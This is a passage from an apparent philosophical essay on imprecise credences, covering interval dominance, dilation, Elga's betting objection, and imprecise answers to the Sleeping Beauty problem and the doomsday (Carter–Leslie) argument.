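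This does not by itself remove the support for Weinberg's reasoning, because the weighting by galaxies may still raise every member's credence in densities near the observed one. Benétreau-Dupin therefore adds interval dominance, a rule that ranks one option above another only if its lowest value in the credal set exceeds the other's highest. Suppose the weighting raises every member's credence in a density near the observed one, and the range moves from 0.1–0.6 to 0.31–0.86. The lowest credence after the weighting (0.31) is still below the highest before it (0.6), so under this rule the observation does not support the prediction.

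Benétreau-Dupin admits that the rule is very demanding and arguably too coarse for most inferences. In the earlier example of a coin that might be heads-heavy, a single head moved the range of credences from 0.2–0.8 to 0.43–0.92. Under interval dominance, that head is no evidence that the coin is heads-heavy, and it takes three heads in a row for the lowest credence to exceed the original maximum of 0.8. He defends using the rule in cosmology by arguing that the anthropic explanation has no plausible rival yet, so it should gain credence only if it does better than any unknown alternative might have done. Under less demanding rules, he claims only that a wide credal set weakens the support.

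Interval dominance also conflicts with Joyce's model, which requires an agent to prefer any option that every member of the credal set ranks higher. In the three-ball example, every member rightly prefers a bet on "ball 1 or ball 2" to a bet on ball 1 with the same prize, because the wider bet wins whenever the narrower one does. Interval dominance ranks neither bet above the other, because the lowest credence in "ball 1 or ball 2" is 0.1 and the highest in ball 1 is 0.9. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* relies on this result to satisfy Norton's demand for non-additivity, which the credal set cannot satisfy without the decision rule. The rule also doesn't stop the Carter–Leslie shift for a moderately imprecise reasoner, because when the range moves from 0.01–0.5 to 0.91–0.999, the new lowest credence exceeds the old highest.

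### Dilation and Elga's bets

Dilation occurs when a credence becomes less precise whatever you learn. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about some claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with "X" showing. The probability functions in your set that give X a high probability now give heads a high probability, and those that give X a low probability give heads a low one, so your credence in heads widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. It would have widened in the same way if "not X" had come up.

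White objects that if you know your credence will be imprecise tomorrow, it should be imprecise today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two possible results leave you with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both, and that for each credence function in the set, the present credence equals the expected later credence. Benétreau-Dupin cites a similar reply from Joyce. This kind of dilation, in which learning makes a precise credence imprecise, does not affect the Carter–Leslie shift, because your rank favours the smaller total on every credence function in the set.

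The philosopher Adam Elga used a betting example to object to imprecise credences. Suppose your credence that a coin will land heads covers everything from 0 to 1, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so you may apparently refuse each one. Yet accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise, but later acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets. Even interval dominance forbids refusing both if you choose between complete plans before the first offer, because accepting both is certain to yield 5 and refusing both is certain to yield 0.

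## Do imprecise credences also resolve Sleeping Beauty?

Sleeping Beauty is a puzzle about what to believe when you have lost track of the day. Benétreau-Dupin discusses it in "Lost in the Multiverse", the fourth chapter of his 2015 dissertation, but not in either of his two papers. The chapter doesn't use imprecise credences. Daniel Singer's *Sleeping beauty should be imprecise* (2014) does, and reaches a different answer.

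### The problem and Elga's argument

The standard version of Sleeping Beauty comes from Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

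Halfers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty seems to learn nothing from waking, since she was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on repetition or bets:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. It would then be Monday or Tuesday, and the two wakings feel exactly alike. She should give them equal credence, so "tails and Monday" is as probable as "tails and Tuesday".
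2. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence in heads would then concern a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and it should be 1/2. So "heads and Monday" is as probable as "tails and Monday".
3. These three possibilities are equally probable and there are no others, so each has a probability of 1/3.

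Halfers have to reject part of this argument, and David Lewis rejected the second step. He gave heads 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings 1/4, so Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls this result a bitter pill. "Double halfers" avoid it by keeping heads at 1/2 before and after she learns the day, but they have to give up ordinary Bayesian updating on that kind of evidence.

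Elga's answer also has the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be, and could have predicted the fall on Sunday.

### The quizzer behind the screen

Benétreau-Dupin has a reason to resist Elga's argument, because a generalised form of it supports SIA. Suppose a die determines how many people exist, each in a numbered room. Elga's reasoning then multiplies the odds on each result by the number of people it creates, which favours larger populations in the same way SIA does.

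He argues that the puzzle is about observation bias, the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be recorded than others. In his version, which involves no sleep or drug, a quizzer sits behind a screen and repeatedly tosses a fair coin that lands silently on a mat. Before tossing again, the quizzer asks Beauty which side came up, once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. Beauty knows that he does this.

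Suppose that at each question she can pay a price p for a bet that returns $1 if the toss was heads. After heads she gains 1 − p once, and after tails she loses p twice. If her credence in heads is x, the bets on a toss are fair when

x(1 − p) − (1 − x)2p = 0, which gives p = x/(2 − x).

When x is 1/2, the fair price is 1/3. Benétreau-Dupin, who adapts the calculation from Cisewski and colleagues, concludes that Beauty can still believe the coin is fair while paying only a third of a dollar. Her price is that low because the quizzer questions her twice when the coin lands tails.

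The calculation shows that a price of 1/3 doesn't prove a credence of 1/3, but it doesn't prove a credence of 1/2 either. A thirder reaches the same price by valuing each bet on its own, with a credence of 1/3 that it will pay. Nobody should combine the two methods. Someone who put x at 1/3 and also counted the tails loss twice would pay at most 1/5, and would turn down bets at 1/4 that make money in the long run.

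(Benétreau-Dupin also says that Beauty will do better if she answers "heads" only a third of the time. Answering that way at random makes her right in five cases out of nine, which is better than half, but always answering "tails" makes her right in two out of three.)

A thirder can object that the puzzle disappears without the drug, because it depends on Beauty being unable to tell one waking from the other. Suppose the quizzer tosses the coin only once. Beauty remembers his questions, so she knows which one is the first, and when he asks it her credence in heads is 1/2. If he asks again, she knows that the coin landed tails.

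In a long series of tosses she doesn't need to forget anything. If she counts the questions, her credence that the current toss was heads is 1/2 at the first question, 1/4 at the second and 3/8 at the third, and soon settles close to 1/3. This is ordinary uncertainty about the world, since she doesn't know whether question 50, say, follows heads or tails. So Benétreau-Dupin is right that an answer of 1/3 can arise without any uncertainty about one's own location. But here 1/3 is her credence as well as her betting price. Her credence is 1/2 in a different claim, that a toss picked out by its own number, such as the thirtieth, landed heads. Elga's problem has only one toss, so the two claims can't differ in this way, and a thirder can accept everything about the quizzer and still answer 1/3 in the original problem.

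The quizzer is more useful against cosmologists who cite Sleeping Beauty as a reason to treat all possible locations of observers as equally likely. Suppose the researchers roll a die and wake Beauty once if it shows a 1 and twice otherwise. Treating the three possible wakings as equally likely would give her a credence of 1/3 that the die shows a 1. Correcting for the number of questions gives 1/11, because the other results are together five times as likely and each brings twice as many questions. The correct credence therefore still depends on the chances of the outcomes, and in cosmology nobody knows those chances.

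Benétreau-Dupin denies that the correction carries over to our own existence, because we are not woken twice. If a die determines how many people exist, the fact that you exist should not change your credences in its results. Learning that you are in room 1 should then make your credence in each result proportional to its chance divided by the number of rooms for that result. He counts it as an advantage that his account allows this kind of learning. But the formula is the Carter–Leslie shift, with room numbers in place of birth ranks. His treatment of Sleeping Beauty therefore keeps the shift but removes the boost to results with more people that would have cancelled it.

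### Singer's interval

Singer thinks both traditional answers are too precise. In his view, Beauty's evidence is incomplete and supports no single number, so her credence in heads should be the interval from 0 to 1/2.

A short calculation, separate from Singer's own argument, shows how such an interval can arise. Keep Elga's second step and drop his first. Let q be Beauty's credence that it is Monday if the coin landed tails, and let a be her credence in "heads and Monday". By the second step, her credence in "tails and Monday" is also a. This is a fraction q of her whole credence in tails, which must therefore be a/q. Heads and tails add up to 1, so a + a/q = 1, and

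p(heads) = q/(1 + q).

| Credence that it is Monday, given tails (q) | Credence in heads |
|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

If Beauty's credal set contains every value of q, her credence in heads spans the whole of Singer's interval. The member with q = 1/2 gives Elga's answer. The halfers' answer of 1/2 is also in the set, but the member that gives it assigns probability 1 to its being Monday, whereas Lewis reached 1/2 while treating the two tails wakings as equally likely.

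The interval disappears once Beauty learns that it is Monday, because every member of the set then has a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads. Because of belief inertia, a hint about the day would leave the interval as wide as before, unless something other than ignorance limited q.

The interval also makes her betting worse unless she plans ahead. If the $1 bet on heads is priced at $0.20, her expected gain on waking ranges from -$0.20 to $0.30, so some decision rules allow her to refuse. On Sunday she can work out, from the fair coin and the number of wakings and without using q, that accepting at every waking yields an average profit of $0.20 per experiment.

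### Bovens's variant and Kim's reply

Singer's own argument uses a variant by the philosopher Luc Bovens. *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens 2010) starts with a soldier, Judy, who has been dropped somewhere in an area with four equal quadrants. Half is Red and half is Blue, and each half contains a headquarters quadrant and a Second Company quadrant. A reliable source tells her that if she is in Red, she is at headquarters. If this only rules out the quadrant "Red and Second Company", three equally likely quadrants remain and her credence in Red is 1/3. Replacing Red with heads and headquarters with Monday gives Elga's result, a credence of 1/3 in heads.

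Bovens soon withdrew the analogy in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010), written with J. L. Ferreira. Judy should take into account how the source chose its message as well as what the message was. Suppose the source always says either "if you are in Red, you are at headquarters" or "if you are in Red, you are with Second Company". Both are true whenever she is in Blue, and the source then tosses a coin to choose between them. The source is certain to give the first message if she is at headquarters in Red, but has only a 1/2 chance of giving it if she is in Blue. Her credence in Red after hearing it is therefore 1/2, not 1/3.

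In the Sleeping Beauty version of the variant, Beauty learns the rules of the experiment only after she wakes. Singer argues that her credence in heads should then be the interval from 0 to 1/2, and that it should be the same in Elga's problem because the two cases are alike in the relevant respects.

Namjoong Kim's *Limitation of analogy in the Sleeping Beauty debate* (2020) disputes both parts. Singer treats heads and tails as still equally likely after Beauty learns that the researchers wake her on both days if the coin lands tails. Kim points out that this rule eliminates the tails possibilities with only one waking but no heads possibilities, so it generally favours heads. The rule that they wake her only on Monday if the coin lands heads then eliminates some heads possibilities. Her final credence in heads depends on how likely she had thought each schedule. If she had given 60% to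 a single waking on Monday and 20% to wakings on both days, it would be 0.75, which is outside Singer's interval.

Kim also argues that the variant leaves out an important part of the story, and that filling it in either removes the reason for the interval or makes the case unlike Elga's. Of the seven works that PhilArchive lists as citing Singer's paper, Kim's is the only direct reply. Ackermans (2024) mentions the imprecise answer in *Sleeping Beauty* but explicitly leaves it aside.

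Kim's criticism defeats the argument from Bovens's variant, but the interval has another possible source. In his 2026 paper, Ackermans imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream every morning, before the researchers decide whether to wake her. While dreaming, she doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and her credence in heads is 1/2. Waking then rules out "heads and Tuesday". If m is her dreaming credence that it is Monday, and the day and the coin are independent, her credence in heads on waking is m/(1 + m), the same formula as before.

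Ackermans uses this case to argue against Lewis. As long as Beauty thinks it might be Tuesday, waking must lower her credence in heads below 1/2, but it lowers it to 1/3 only if m is exactly 1/2. Someone who thinks a dreaming Beauty should have no precise credence about the day can instead accept every m below 1, which yields all of Singer's interval except 1/2. A halfer can reply that Beauty doesn't dream in Elga's version.

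### Must Beauty treat Monday and Tuesday alike?

If q has to be 1/2, Singer's interval shrinks to the single value 1/3. Elga's principle requires q to be 1/2, because the two tails wakings belong to the same possible world and feel the same. Singer anticipated that opponents would argue this way, and offered an objection to the principle.

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, by Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, defends a principle of this kind, on which an observer should predict as if chosen at random from all the observer-moments that share their state of mind. It defends the principle on the grounds that following it maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. The paper also weights each possible universe by the number of such moments in it, so the tails world, with two awakenings, gets twice the weight of the heads world, and Beauty's credence in heads is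 1/3.

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that credences of this sort only encode our practical goals. Let q be Beauty's credence that it is Monday, given that the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants q to be as accurate as possible and measures the error at each waking by the squared distance from the truth. The total error is (1 − q)² on Monday plus q² on Tuesday, which is lowest when q is 1/2. But if accuracy on Monday matters three times as much to her as accuracy on Tuesday, the best value is 3/4. The best credence therefore depends on what she cares about, and an argument that counts every observer equally might depend on practical goals in the same way.

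Adlam also appeals to Bertrand's paradox, in which the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. If Beauty spends thirty minutes awake on Monday and ten on Tuesday, counting wakings gives a q of 1/2, but counting minutes gives 3/4.

This helps Singer less than it may seem to. If rationality doesn't determine q, Beauty may be free to choose any precise value. Singer needs the stronger claim that no precise value is acceptable.

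Other critics of indifference keep q at 1/2 in this case. In a 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues consider giving less prior probability to positions in which you would be massively deceived. They are responding to the threat from Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, last for a moment and have random experiences. If most minds with your evidence were Boltzmann brains, indifference would make you believe that you are probably hallucinating. But their bias only favors undeceived positions over deceived ones. Beauty is undeceived at both wakings, so the two still get equal weight.

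Even where the bias applies, it changes q to another precise number. If Beauty were massively deceived on Tuesday and gave that waking a tenth of Monday's weight, q would be about 0.91 and her credence in heads about 0.48. Dogramaci and colleagues also show that the bias has a drawback, because it can give the two sides of a fair coin unequal prior probabilities when one side leads to more deceived people.

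One defence of indifference may leave q open. Builes's *Center Indifference and Skepticism* defends a more precise form of the principle. According to Dogramaci and colleagues, it requires something like indifference only between positions at the same time. Beauty's two wakings are a day apart, so a principle with that restriction would not apply to them.

### Ignorance about the world and about one's place in it

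Someone who doesn't know the total population, N, lacks information about the world, and evidence about wars or asteroids could supply some of it. Beauty, by contrast, doesn't know which day it is. She already knows that if the coin landed tails, both wakings happen and feel the same. Learning more about the history of the world would not help her unless she also learned which day it was.

This makes it harder to call her evidence incomplete. She knows that the two wakings are alike in every way she can detect, much as someone may know that a coin is fair, although the comparison is imperfect because no random process selected her current waking. With only two wakings to consider, equal credence is also a more natural choice than any particular prior over all possible values of N. The case for an imprecise credence is therefore weaker here than for N.

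The two proposals also put the imprecision in different places. Benétreau-Dupin makes the prior for N imprecise and leaves the likelihood at 1/N, although that likelihood is itself an assumption of indifference about one's place in the birth order. Singer's approach would keep the prior and make the likelihood imprecise. Suppose the probability of your rank on each total could differ from 1/N by a factor of up to 10 in either direction. The factor of 1,000 in the Carter–Leslie shift would become a range from 10 to 100,000, and a prior credence of 5% in the smaller total would rise to between 34% and 99.98%. Every probability function in the set would still shift towards an earlier end, unless the permitted factor exceeded about 32. With no limit on that factor, the 5% could become anything between 0 and 1, and the evidence about nuclear war and asteroids behind it would no longer affect the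 result.
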